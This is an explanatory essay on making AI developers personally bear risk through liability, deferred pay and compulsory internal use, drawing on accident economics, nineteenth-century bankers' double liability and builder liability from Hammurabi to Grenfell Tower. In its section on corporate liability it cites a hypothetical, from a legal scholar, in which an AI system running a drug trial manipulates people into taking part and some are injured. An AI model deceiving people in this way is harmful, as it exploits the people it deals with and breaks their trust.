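# Making AI developers personally bear the risks of their systems

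## The three proposals and how personal risk is supposed to produce care

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm and a court awards damages, the company that built it or the company's insurer ordinarily pays. The people who decided to release the system usually keep their salaries, shares and liberty. Several proposals would make those people bear some of the risk personally.

Personal exposure is what an individual decision-maker stands to lose if the system does harm, whether money, liberty, career, health or life. It is popularly called "skin in the game", a phrase that the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb did much to turn into a rule about risk. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to bear some of the damage. They trace the idea to Hammurabi's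 code, which is some 3,800 years old and put a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner.

The proposals mainly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some conclude that developers already share the danger and need no further reason to be careful. Others find it strange that people who issue such warnings have so little to lose from a smaller disaster.

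### What each proposal would do

Compulsory internal use would require a developer's own staff to work with a new model for a time before its public release. Engineers and managers would encounter its faults in their own code, files and correspondence while the company could still hold the model back. Taleb and Sandis illustrate the general rule with a cook, who should test his own food, and people who repair helicopters, who should be ready to take random flights in them. They also recognize exceptions, since a barber cannot cut his own hair and a healthy chemist should not take a cancer drug. The rule has a further limit with AI because a model that writes good code for its makers may also help a stranger run a scam, and the makers would not experience that harm by using the model at work.

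Personal liability means that an individual, and not only the company, can be legally required to pay for harm or be punished for it. It would fall on founders and executives, but only after the harm had happened and a court had worked out who decided what. Tsetis (2026) argues for it in *No one is personally accountable for AI*. He cofounded a hair-supplement company, says he was legally answerable for its products, and now invests in Anthropic and xAI. He would not punish executives for every failure. He wants consequences for those who release a system despite knowing of serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether those consequences should be civil or criminal. The choice matters because someone else can pay an executive's fine, but the executive would have to serve a prison sentence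 personally.

Under deferred pay tied to safety, a developer would withhold part of its staff's pay for some years and release it only if its systems had done no serious harm in the meantime. Cancelling the money before it is paid is called malus, and taking it back afterwards is called clawback. The rule would affect anyone whose withheld pay was large enough that losing it would hurt, and it could apply as soon as a failure came to light, without a victim first having to win a lawsuit. The proposal responds to a complaint by Taleb and Sandis that managers who lose money do not return their bonuses. By their figures, American corporate managers took home more than $400 billion between 2000 and 2010, while stock market investors ended up as much as $2 trillion worse off than if they had stayed in cash or treasury bills.

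### Incentives, information and selection

Personal risk is supposed to produce care because a person who will share in a loss has a motive to prevent it. Taleb and Sandis add that rewarding people for good years without penalizing them for bad ones encourages bets that nearly always pay a little but very rarely fail enormously, because the bonuses arrive before the failure. An outsider cannot spot such a bet from its track record, which looks excellent until the failure. An inspector cannot easily find it either, since a builder knows better than any inspector where he skimped on the foundations. Making the builder share the loss is supposed to make him unwilling to skimp, even where an inspector would not notice.

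Developers' use of their own systems can also help in a way that does not depend on their having anything at stake. Engineers who work with a model every day find out what it gets wrong sooner and in more detail than they would from a report.

Pay and liability provide no such first-hand information. At most they prompt people to look for it, and there is disagreement about whether they do even that. Tsetis recalls that legal responsibility made him worry about dangers missing from the safety checklist and make sure that problems reached him early. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects nearly the opposite from the liability of AI companies, because the prospect of damages will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks when society relies on them to discover those risks. The effect probably depends largely on what the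 law punishes. Executives who are liable only for dangers they knew about have a reason to avoid finding out, while liability for dangers they should have found gives them a reason to look. Tsetis's own list leans towards punishing what executives knew, a standard that is easier to defend as fair but also easier to escape by not finding out.

Exposure to risk may also change who does the job. Taleb and Sandis describe it as a filter. Bad drivers share the risks of the road, so in time they crash and stop endangering others. Such a filter needs many small failures to work. If a careless developer's first serious failure is the catastrophe, the filter removes that developer too late to prevent it.

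Deterring careless people from entering the field would take effect sooner, but it is a blunt method. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analysed a similar legal rule, which requires people to have a minimum amount of wealth to lose before they take up a dangerous activity. The rule keeps out the people who would take the least care, but also some whose activity would have been worth its risks.

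Another worry is that personal risk may deter the wrong people from serving as executives and directors. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, report that fear of lawsuits has long been a leading reason for candidates to refuse board seats, and warn that those who serve may become excessively cautious. Reckless candidates have less reason to refuse because they don't expect an accident. Taleb and Sandis similarly concede in a footnote that overconfident chief executives who put a great deal of their own money into their companies can take more risk as a result.

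### What a precaution is worth, and to whom

Economists who study accident law treat care as an expense. In the model that the Harvard economist Steven Shavell uses, *x* is the cost of the care someone takes, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident given that care, and *h* is the harm if it happens. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, which means spending on care until one more dollar saves only one dollar of expected harm. Someone who would have to pay for all the harm minimizes the same sum, so they choose the same level of care. Someone whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* can lose only *y*, so they minimize *x + p(x)y* instead and spend less on care.

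Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm by half a percentage point. Half a percent of $10 billion is $50 million, so society gains $30 million on average. But if the developer has only $2 billion to lose, the precaution is worth half a percent of that to it, or $10 million, which is half what it costs. A developer that cared only about its own money would skip the precaution unless it had at least $4 billion at stake.

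A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats an accident costing $100,000 like one costing $30,000. Such people take too little care and engage in dangerous activities they should avoid. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, because it would never have to pay for most of that damage. Limited liability caps what victims can recover, because a company's owners can lose only what they invested. Once the company's money and insurance run out, victims normally cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings.

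Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) considers a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Trout, who works for a firm that underwrites AI risks, thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay that much, but quite plausible that it would bankrupt many of the startups. The leading startups have grown enormously since mid-2025, when he made that assessment, so fewer of them are now judgment-proof at that level. No developer could pay for the largest harms, such as an engineered pandemic. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

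The legal standard also affects whether the company takes the precaution. Under strict liability a company pays for the harm however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the chance of the $10 billion harm is 1.5 percent without the precaution and 1 percent with it. Under strict liability, the precaution still saves the company an expected $10 million. Under negligence, if a court would regard the precaution as part of reasonable care, taking it removes the company's entire expected liability of $30 million (1.5 percent of $2 billion), so the company spends the $20 million.

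Shavell proved the general point, and Ramakrishnan applies it to AI. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion must choose between two releases. One has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of doing $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would ruin it. Negligence does give it a reason, because the extra care may persuade a jury not to hold it liable.

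But to apply a negligence rule, a court has to know what reasonable care is. Weil objects that courts in negligence cases ask whether a developer took well-established precautions, and seldom whether it should have built or released the system at all. Those precautions may not be enough, because AI's safety problems remain unsolved.

In practice, the decision is made by a person whose gains and losses differ from the company's. An executive might gain $300,000 by skipping the precaution, perhaps through a bonus for releasing on time, and stand to lose $40 million of his own money if the harm occurs. Taking the precaution lowers his expected loss by half a percent of $40 million, or $200,000, so he skips it. If he had $70 million at risk, the reduction would be $350,000, and he would take the precaution.

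Carelessness stops being worthwhile for an individual once his personal stake reaches $60 million, less than one percent of the harm. This is the best economic argument for personal exposure. No individual could pay for a $10 billion disaster, but his stake only has to be large enough relative to his gain from carelessness, which is also small.

The same arithmetic shows how easily the effect disappears. If the executive thinks he has an even chance of escaping blame, the tipping point doubles to $120 million. If he believes the precaution cuts the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, then even with $70 million at stake it is worth just $70,000 to him, and he skips it. A personal stake, however large, gives little reason for care to someone who thinks the danger is close to zero.

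A personal stake can also lead to too much precaution. Because the company pays for the precaution, an executive with $70 million at risk would approve this one just as readily if it cost the company $200 million, four times what it is worth to society. Acting to protect oneself from blame instead of to reduce harm is called defensive practice, and a large enough stake rewards it.

### Who pays when a director loses

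This reasoning holds only if the executive bears the loss himself, which he usually does not. Through indemnification, companies promise to pay the legal costs and damages of their directors, officers and sometimes staff. They also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays if the company is bankrupt and cannot. If either covers the whole bill, the executive no longer has $70 million at risk, so the precaution saves him nothing and he keeps his $300,000.

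Black and colleagues studied how often this protection failed for outside directors, the board members of a public company who hold no management job in it, from 1980 to 2005. Public records seldom show who paid a settlement, so they searched court decisions and the press and interviewed senior partners at 91 law firms, as well as insurers and insurance brokers. They found thirteen cases in which outside directors had paid damages or legal costs with their own money. For comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone.

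Only one of the thirteen payments followed a trial. That case, over the sale of Trans Union, settled for $23.5 million, of which insurance covered $10 million. According to the public account, the family that controlled the buyer paid the rest and asked each director only to give $135,000 to charity. Trans Union's chief executive made the donation for several directors who would have found it a strain.

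In 2005, after two of the biggest frauds in American corporate history, twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million between them, and ten Enron directors paid $14.5 million in two settlements. These payments alarmed company boards more than any others. The lead investors had insisted that directors pay personally, to send a message to other boards. But the WorldCom directors paid an average of only about $2 million each. If the executive in the example risked losing that much, the precaution would be worth $10,000 to them, while skipping it would gain them $300,000. Black and colleagues concluded that a well-insured outside director runs a serious risk only when the company is insolvent, the claim is strong and larger than the insurance, and the people most to blame are also rich enough to be worth pursuing. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a shorter comparison across countries from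 the same research, reports that the law varies greatly between countries but directors almost never pay anywhere.

These figures do not settle the matter for AI executives. The count left out insider trading and excluded managers, who know more, decide more and are easier targets than directors. For example, Black and colleagues excluded a $4 million settlement paid by the founder of a technology company because he had been its chief executive. Directors were also far more afraid than the record justified. Deterrence depends on what people expect, so a false belief that they are exposed may produce some real care while it lasts. The harm directors did suffer was mostly lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputations, none of which an insurer can bear for them.

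### Raising the company's stake instead

Most of the legal scholarship on AI harm focuses on companies rather than individuals, and tries to make what the company stands to lose match the damage. Weil would make developers strictly liable, as the law already does with people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, and would add punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. A court would make the responsible company pay for those injuries and also for the larger catastrophe that the same tendency to deceive might have caused. The court would not wait for a real catastrophe because that might leave no solvent company to sue, or no working court.

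The scheme depends on how many near misses come before a catastrophe. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with ten they can cover only ten times that sum. If the largest insurable sum is $20 billion, as Trout puts it, the limit is $20 trillion in the first case, enough to cover another coronavirus pandemic. In the second it is $200 billion, which would cover little more than the damage from another Hurricane Katrina.

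Friedman's answer is shared residual liability. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't fully pay for, all the others would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, calculated from factors such as computing power and AI revenue. American states already protect policyholders in a similar way when an insurance company fails. Rivals would then have a financial reason to watch one another and share safety tools. The obvious objection is that a developer may grow careless if its competitors will cover its losses. Friedman's simplest reply is to make competitors pay only after the company that caused the catastrophe has spent everything it has.

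Compulsory insurance replaces a possible future loss with a premium due now. Shavell's later paper describes someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If he must buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 instead of $100. But this works only if the insurer can see how careful he is. Otherwise his premium stays the same whatever he does, the cover removes his fear of the loss, and he may well take less care than before.

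Advocates think insurers would scrutinise developers closely. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory insurance is better than bills under which developers would pick and pay their own safety certifiers, because an insurer risks its own capital on its judgment. Trout favours a narrow version in which a few large developers cover one another's catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer.

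In the worked example, any of these measures might raise the company's stake from $2 billion to above the $4 billion at which the precaution pays for itself. But the money would still belong to shareholders, rival companies or insurers, and the executive would still gain $300,000 by skipping the precaution unless his pay terms changed. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. Managers also hold their posts for a few years at a time, while the dangers may take decades to appear.

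Personal exposure is meant to close that gap between the company and the person, but it is not obvious that the law has to do this. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, ask whether punishing employees is worthwhile when the company is already liable. A company that faces the full cost of an accident can put pressure on employees through pay, promotion and dismissal, and it knows better than a court who was careless. The case for penalizing individuals is strongest when the company cannot pay the damages and so has little reason to discipline anyone, when dismissal is a trivial penalty compared with the harm, or when the person who took the risk is the founder, who would have to do the dismissing. Shavell's earlier paper mentions prison as a threat that can still influence people when the loss of their assets would not, though imprisonment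 is expensive for society.

People can avoid the personal risk under each of the three proposals. A company can reimburse a fine or buy insurance against a settlement. A board that cancels a bonus can grant a new one the following year. A developer told to use its own model first can give it to a junior team that does no critical work, while the people who will decide on the release keep using the old one.

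## Bankers whose own property was at stake in nineteenth-century New England

A bank president in New England in the 1870s had few of these ways to avoid personal risk. He could rarely buy protection against his bank's failure, and if it failed, the federal regulator could pursue him for his own money. But some presidents were partly protected because of the year they married. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses this accident of timing to test whether bankers with less to lose ran riskier banks. On most of the paper's measures they did, although many of the differences were moderate.

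### How a wedding date changed what a banker could lose

The presidents in the study ran national banks, which held federal charters. They earned a flat salary with no bonus but were usually large shareholders. The about 100 presidents whose holdings are known owned an average of 20 percent of their banks.

Those shares carried double liability. If a bank failed and could not repay its depositors, the shareholders lost their investment, and the regulator could make them pay up to the same amount again. Waikar (2018), in *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?*, gives the example of a banker with $10,000 in his bank who could lose that and up to $10,000 more. Shareholders could not avoid this by selling at the last moment, because the law voided sales by anyone who knew the bank was insolvent. In the 1870s the regulator demanded $6.8 million from the shareholders of failed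 banks and eventually collected 41 percent of it. Some of those who did not pay had no money left, and some could not be found.

How much a president could lose also depended on what the law counted as his. Under the old common law, a wife's movable property, such as cash and shares, became her husband's when they married. His creditors could take it, along with the income from her land. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The US Constitution bars states from impairing existing contracts, so these laws covered only couples who married afterwards. A Massachusetts banker who married in April 1855 risked nearly everything the household owned, while one who married that June risked only his own property. A banker could not protect his own fortune by giving it to his wife, because the laws did not cover gifts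 from a husband.

This comes close to an experiment because two presidents in the same county and year, under the same regulator, could have different amounts to lose because of a marriage law passed years before. The researchers traced 546 of the 687 men who served as presidents between 1867 and 1873. They followed 507 banks and had complete information for 413 of the 494 that were open in 1873. They compared presidents of similar age, because the shielded ones were on average ten years younger than the others and younger men may take more risk anyway. The shielded presidents still had their own wealth at stake, so the study compares greater exposure with lesser exposure.

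An earlier version by Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018) uses a simple model to explain why the shield should matter. A cautious banker can take few enough deposits to repay them all even in a bad year, or so many that the bank will fail in a bad year. If everything his family owns is at risk, he avoids taking that many. If his wife's property is safe and large enough to live on, taking more deposits becomes attractive. He also prefers riskier investments, because once the bank fails he is left with the same amount however large its losses are. In effect, he is judgment-proof for the worst losses while still living in a rich household.

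Elijah Drew of Boston was one of the shielded bankers. His first wife died in 1854, and he remarried in 1855 under the new law. In 1872 he started the Eleventh Ward Bank, with about $45,000 of its shares in his name. A year later his wife inherited $250,000 from her father, while Drew's own wealth was mostly in heavily mortgaged property. The bank examiner complained constantly about low reserves and creative bookkeeping. Some supposedly safe commercial loans turned out to depend on land speculation in Houston, Texas. Drew ignored the examiner's advice not to pay a dividend.

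The bank collapsed in 1877. The regulator claimed $140,000 from Drew, partly under double liability and partly because he had guaranteed many of the bank's loans, but recovered nothing. Mrs Drew had promised to support the bank, but she changed her mind when she learned the size of the losses, and then claimed some of her husband's remaining assets as her own.

### How much more risk the shielded bankers took

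In 1873 the average bank held $134 of loans and securities for every $100 of capital. By the estimates in the 2018 version, a bank with a shielded president held $7 to $11 more, funded mostly by deposits. That is roughly the difference between a bank in the middle of the ranking on this ratio and one two-thirds of the way up. When Koudijs and colleagues compared the same banks under different presidents, the estimated gap shrank to $4.50 and became less certain.

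Moody Currier of the Amoskeag National Bank in New Hampshire went much further than average. His wife died in 1869, and he immediately married into a prominent family under the new law. He raised the interest he paid depositors to 6 percent, and within four years his bank's loans and securities grew from $138 to $225 per $100 of capital.

Shielded presidents were also slower to admit losses. Before the financial panic of 1873, they had no more overdue loans than other presidents, but they wrote down about $4 less for every $1,000 they had lent. Writing off a bad loan usually meant cutting the dividend, so a president who wanted to keep paying it could renew the loan and hope the borrower would eventually repay. The $4 estimate is rather imprecise because most banks wrote down nothing in most years.

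The more exposed bankers here hid less, which is relevant to the fear that personal exposure makes people hide problems. This is probably because double liability applied when a bank failed, not when a bad loan was discovered. A bank president therefore had a reason to accept a small loss early to avoid having to help pay for a large one later.

The differences were largest for loans that broke the rules. National banks could not lend any one person more than 10 percent of their paid-in capital on his personal credit, and they could not lend against real estate. But the examiner came only once a year and often could not tell what secured a loan, so many violations surfaced only after the panic. At the average bank, the oversized loans discovered between 1874 and 1880 peaked at 6 percent of its 1873 lending, and mortgages at 4 percent. A shielded president added about 4 percentage points to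 the first figure and 3 to the second. Not every mortgage signaled deception, because a bank could legally take one as extra security on a loan that had gone bad. But in the published version, Koudijs and colleagues call some of the shielded presidents' lending fraudulent.

The worst case was in Providence, Rhode Island, where three national banks lent far more than the limit to a single textile manufacturer, A. & W. Sprague. All three presidents had married under the new laws. After Sprague went bankrupt, the banks had to write off around 80 percent of their loans.

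The depression that followed the panic lasted until 1878. Over those five years the average bank still earned a total of 26 percent of its 1873 capital, while banks with shielded presidents earned 3 to 5 percentage points less. They ended the period with about 13 percent less in deposits and 8 percent less in loans than comparable banks. Their heavier borrowing before the panic explains only about a tenth of these gaps, which suggests that the quality of their loans and their response to the crisis mattered more.

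Several of these estimates would be unconvincing alone. The best reason to believe them is that the effects on borrowing and losses were greatest for presidents whose wives came from relatively rich families. We would expect this pattern if the shield was the cause, because it was worth more to a man whose wife owned more.

Taking more risk did not always end badly. Edwin McNeil, a shielded president in Litchfield, Connecticut, lent mostly to one local railroad, against the regulations. The railroad did well through the depression and McNeil collected generous dividends on his 750 shares, so a depositor who judged him by results would have thought him a sound banker.

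### Were the shielded bankers different to begin with?

Koudijs and colleagues tested whether risky banks sought out shielded presidents by examining 142 changes of president, 46 of which brought in a shielded one. Banks that had borrowed more were slightly more likely to choose a shielded president, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers also found no sign that men timed their weddings around the laws according to their taste for risk. If risk-loving men had waited for the law to change and cautious men had hurried to marry before it did, grooms would have been unusually old just after each law and unusually young just before it, but neither pattern appeared. The results do not seem to come from poorer, more ambitious men marrying rich women and then becoming bankers, because the effect on borrowing was unchanged after controlling for the wealth of the household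 and of both families.

Remarriage is a harder concern to dismiss. About 45 percent of the shielded presidents had outlived an earlier wife, compared with 11 percent of the others. The researchers reasonably treat a wife's death as chance, but a widower chooses whether to marry again and whom. Men who remarried may have differed from men who did not in ways that also affected how they ran a bank.

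The study also tests whether the exposed bankers were too cautious. If they were, nearby businesses should have found it harder to pay for expensive new equipment, such as steam engines. Among 912 firms in the 1870 manufacturing census, those in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but the share of that capital controlled by shielded presidents made no difference. Shielded presidents did not lend more in total either. They seem to have replaced shareholders' money with depositors' money, which made their banks riskier.

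This evidence is reassuring but limited, and Koudijs and colleagues call it only suggestive. Steam power was already spreading quickly by 1870, so bankers with their own property at stake may still have turned away borrowers with more unusual ideas. Koudijs told Waikar that finding the right amount of liability is "a tricky problem".

### Double liability in the Great Depression

In the 1920s national banks still had double liability everywhere, but state-chartered banks followed state law, and some states gave bank shareholders limited liability. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compares state banks under the two rules, about 4,200 in all. It matches neighbouring states in eight pairs, each within one district of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank), and includes only banks of similar size. It also pairs states whose national banks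 failed at similar rates, a sign that the Depression hit both about equally hard.

They counted a bank as distressed if it closed, even temporarily, was taken over by another bank, or had to raise new capital to replace losses. Between 1929 and February 1933, about 37 percent of the banks with limited liability and just under 29 percent of those with double liability became distressed. The rate was 29 percent higher under limited liability, and it was higher in all eight pairs.

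Double liability gives an open bank no extra money to absorb losses, because shareholders make the second payment only after the bank has failed. The lower distress rate must therefore have come from how people behaved. In 1928 the two groups of banks had similar borrowing and cash reserves, so the extra risk probably lay in the quality of their loans or came from gambling after losses had begun.

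The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Aldunate and colleagues used national banks to adjust for local conditions, the gap rose from 8.4 to 10 percentage points, but a gap that large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. When they instead adjusted for all the other differences in state banking rules, the gap fell to 6.3 points. Aldunate and colleagues suspect that most of the effect came from managers and directors, who typically owned large stakes, rather than from shareholders at large. The New England results support that view, although it cannot be tested directly with the Depression data.

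Earlier research was more mixed. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that double liability made banks take less risk but did not guarantee stability in times of widespread distress. In his state-level data from 1892 to 1930, states with limited liability even had fewer failures during banking crises. The later study is a better guide to the Depression because it matched individual banks by region and size. But it is consistent with Grossman's broader point, since more than a quarter of the double-liability banks in that study got into trouble too. A general crisis can make a carefully run bank fail, and it also impoverishes the shareholders who are supposed to pay.

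### Depositors with less reason to watch

Double liability may also have made depositors less watchful. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) make this argument in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, a working paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits. A banker has a reason to lend carefully if he fears that depositors will withdraw their money at the first bad news. If shareholders must pay in again after a failure, depositors will get more of their money back, so it takes worse news to make them leave. In theory, this weaker threat of withdrawals could increase the banker's risk-taking by more or less than having more to lose from failure reduces it.

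They tested this on 302 banks in New York and New Jersey, where only the state-chartered banks in New Jersey had limited liability. They found no reliable difference in cash or capital between the two kinds of bank before the Depression. During the Depression, the limited-liability banks lost an extra 2.75 percent of their deposits every six months, about as much as the typical bank lost in total. They also paid higher interest, presumably because their depositors wanted compensation for the greater risk.

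The two Depression studies conflict less than they seem to. Aldunate and colleagues also found no difference in borrowing or cash before the crash, yet many more of the limited-liability banks later got into trouble. Similar balance sheets in the 1920s are therefore poor evidence that the bankers were equally careful. Aldunate and colleagues suggest that depositors may instead have withdrawn their money because those banks were weaker. The recorded causes of closure favour this explanation, since unpaid loans contributed about three times as much as withdrawals to the extra closures under limited liability.

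Even so, other evidence suggests that depositors or other lenders responded to the guarantee. Bodenhorn found that early American banks borrowed more relative to their capital after a rule change increased their shareholders' liability. Anyone who relies on a penalty to keep managers careful has less reason to check on them, and managers can take advantage of that trust.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that this side effect may have been weaker in New England. Depositors could easily tell a national bank from a state bank by its name, but all the banks in the New England study were national banks, and it was presumably harder to find out when a bank's president had married. Still, in the panic of 1873, deposits fell about 7 percentage points more at banks with shielded presidents than at other banks, so depositors either knew about the shield or had noticed the loans.

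### Why the threat worked on these bankers

New England's banks were small and had no branches, and one man often made the important decisions. An examiner wrote of the president of the Biddeford National Bank in Maine that "his word is law". The person who would lose money was therefore usually the person who had approved the loans. This was less true by the Depression, when many shareholders who had to pay under double liability had played no part in running their banks and were already short of money. Their resentment helped to end the rule after 1933, when federal deposit insurance seemed to make it unnecessary.

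The presidents also had something to lose. The median household of an unshielded president owned $65,000 in 1870, and if half of that had come from the wife, the extra payment would have threatened her half in more than 50 percent of cases. Every banker knew that borrowers could default, and the losses came soon enough for him to pay for them himself. Many loans made in the boom before 1873 went bad within a few years, and between 1876 and 1878 New England's national banks wrote down an eighth of what they had been owed in 1873. By then the losses could be measured in dollars and traced to the banks responsible.

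A president also could not expect anyone else to cover the loss, because there was no deposit insurance and no bank in the region was so large that the government would have had to rescue it. When bad debts appeared at Currier's bank in 1876, depositors began withdrawing their money, and deposits fell from $440,000 to $280,000.

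## Builders and engineers held liable for what they build

Lawmakers have held builders responsible for bad work far longer than bankers for bad loans. A New England bank president often made all the important decisions himself, but hardly anyone does that on a modern building site, so much of construction law deals with who is responsible for which part of the work.

### Hammurabi's builders and the Roman arch

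The famous early example comes from the laws of King Hammurabi of Babylon. *Exercise Codex Hammurabi*, a university course text, dates them to the end of his reign, which ran from 1792 to 1750 BCE. The clauses on houses begin by setting the builder's fee at two shekels per *sar* of surface, or about 17 grams of silver for 36 square metres.

The trade magazine Pro Builder prints a translation of the penalties. A builder whose house killed its owner had to die. If the house killed the owner's son, the builder's son had to die, although the son had decided nothing. A builder whose house killed a slave owed the owner another slave, and one whose house ruined goods had to replace them and rebuild the house at his own expense. If the walls began to lean before he had finished, he had to make them solid at his own expense. That last rule is the most modern, because it gave the builder a reason to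 fix a fault before anyone was hurt.

Historians doubt that judges applied these clauses as written. Thousands of contracts, letters and court records survive from the period, but almost none refer to Hammurabi's laws. The Assyriologists F. R. Kraus and Jean Bottéro thought the text was closer to a learned collection of model judgments than to a statute. Others read it as royal propaganda about a just king. Historians know of no record of a builder's execution under these clauses, so they can't judge from them whether the threat made Babylonian houses safer.

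The popular story that Roman engineers stood under their arches whenever workers hoisted the capstone into place has even less support. No known ancient writer describes the custom, and a widely copied version is a quotation from Michael Armstrong, who was born in the twentieth century. It would also have been a poor test, because a wooden frame holds an arch up while workers place the last stones, and the danger comes when they remove the frame.

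The Roman architect Vitruvius describes a real rule from the Greek city of Ephesus. An architect who took on a public building had to estimate its cost, and the magistrates held his property as security until he finished. If the building cost over a quarter more than his estimate, he paid the excess himself. The rule protected the city's budget but did not address collapses. Vitruvius wished Rome had it too, which suggests that Roman architects had less at stake than the legend implies.

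### Ten-year liability in France

Napoleon's Civil Code of 1804 made architects and contractors responsible for ten years if a building perished because of faulty construction or bad ground. But owners could wait years for their money while experts and courts argued over who was at fault. The Spinetta law of January 1978 kept the ten-year period and added a system of compulsory insurance. It is named after Adrien Spinetta, the engineer who chaired the commission that prepared it.

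Suppose cracks open in the walls of a new block of flats within ten years of the day the owner formally accepted the building. Under article 1792 of the Civil Code, the owner must show that the damage threatens the building's solidity or makes it unfit for use, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The law presumes that the architect, the contractors and anyone else the owner hired directly to design or build it are liable. They can escape liability only by proving that the damage had an outside cause, and bad ground does not count as one. They also cannot exclude this liability in the contract.

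Before work began, the owner had to buy insurance against serious defects, and each builder had to insure his own ten-year liability. The owner's insurer has 60 days to decide whether the policy covers the cracks and 90 days to offer money for repairs, so the owner does not have to wait for the builders to settle who is to blame. The insurer then recovers what it has paid from the insurers of the builders responsible.

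A builder who works without this insurance commits a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison and a fine of up to €75,000. The crime is easy to check for, because a court only has to establish whether the builder had a policy, not whether he designed the foundations well.

The 1978 law also gave legal status to independent technical inspectors, who had worked alongside insurers for decades. The state approves them and bars them from designing or building anything. They review the drawings, visit the site and tell the owner whether they think the building will be solid and safe. The owner must hire one for certain buildings, including very tall ones and those that admit large numbers of the public. The inspectors also bear the ten-year liability, within the limits of the task they accepted, so they too have a reason to find faults.

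Insurance covers most of the loss, so a careless French builder mainly risks higher premiums, a deductible on each claim, and trouble finding cover. A builder using a new material or technique may also need a favourable assessment from a panel of experts, and without it insurers may charge him more or refuse to cover him. This protects owners from untested ideas, though it presumably also delays some good ones.

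### The engineer's licence and seal

American states rely more on a named individual. Wyoming began licensing engineers in 1907, and every state now does. A candidate usually earns an engineering degree, passes a general exam, works under supervision for about four years and passes a second exam in a specialty before a state board grants the licence. The engineer can then put a personal seal on drawings he prepared or closely supervised, and cities normally require sealed drawings before they permit a large structure.

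The seal gives the engineer power as well as responsibility. A developer who wants thinner beams can dismiss an engineer who objects, but must still find another who is willing to seal the drawings. If the work turns out to be incompetent, the licensing board can revoke the licence of the engineer who sealed it, a loss that insurance cannot reverse even if it pays the damages.

The collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, tested this system. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one, and on 17 July 1981 both fell into the crowded lobby, killing 114 people.

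In the original design, both walkways hung from the same long steel rods. At each support, a nut beneath the fourth-floor beam held up only the fourth-floor walkway, because the rod carried the lower walkway's weight directly to the roof. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. Each fourth-floor connection then had to carry the weight of both walkways, twice the original load. Investigators from the National Bureau of Standards found that the original connection could have held only about 60 percent of the load required by the city's building code. The change reduced this to about 30 percent.

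Nobody at the engineering firm had calculated the strength of the altered connection. The engineers later argued that designing it was the fabricator's job, while the fabricator thought the engineers had already designed it. Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, had sealed the structural drawings, and his firm had approved the fabricator's version. Because of his seal, Missouri law held him responsible for the connection even if he had delegated its design. In 1985 an administrative judge found Gillum and his project engineer, Daniel Duncan, guilty of gross negligence, and the state board revoked their licences the following year. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges.

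Gillum had his career at stake and still did not check the connection, because he did not know it was faulty. The seal was more useful afterwards, when it kept two firms from blaming each other indefinitely. Blame was also easier to assign because the building code stated the required load, and any competent engineer could have worked out that the connection would not carry it.

### How responsibility was spread at Grenfell Tower

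England does not require engineers to hold a licence, and no single person had sealed the design when contractors refurbished Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in west London. In June 2017 a kitchen fire spread through the new cladding and killed 72 people. The heading of a High Court judgment in *Abdel-Kader and ors -v- Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea and ors* (Fontaine, 2022) lists at least sixteen defendants to the victims' claims, including the council, two government departments, the architects, the contractors and several manufacturers. One cladding company was already in liquidation.

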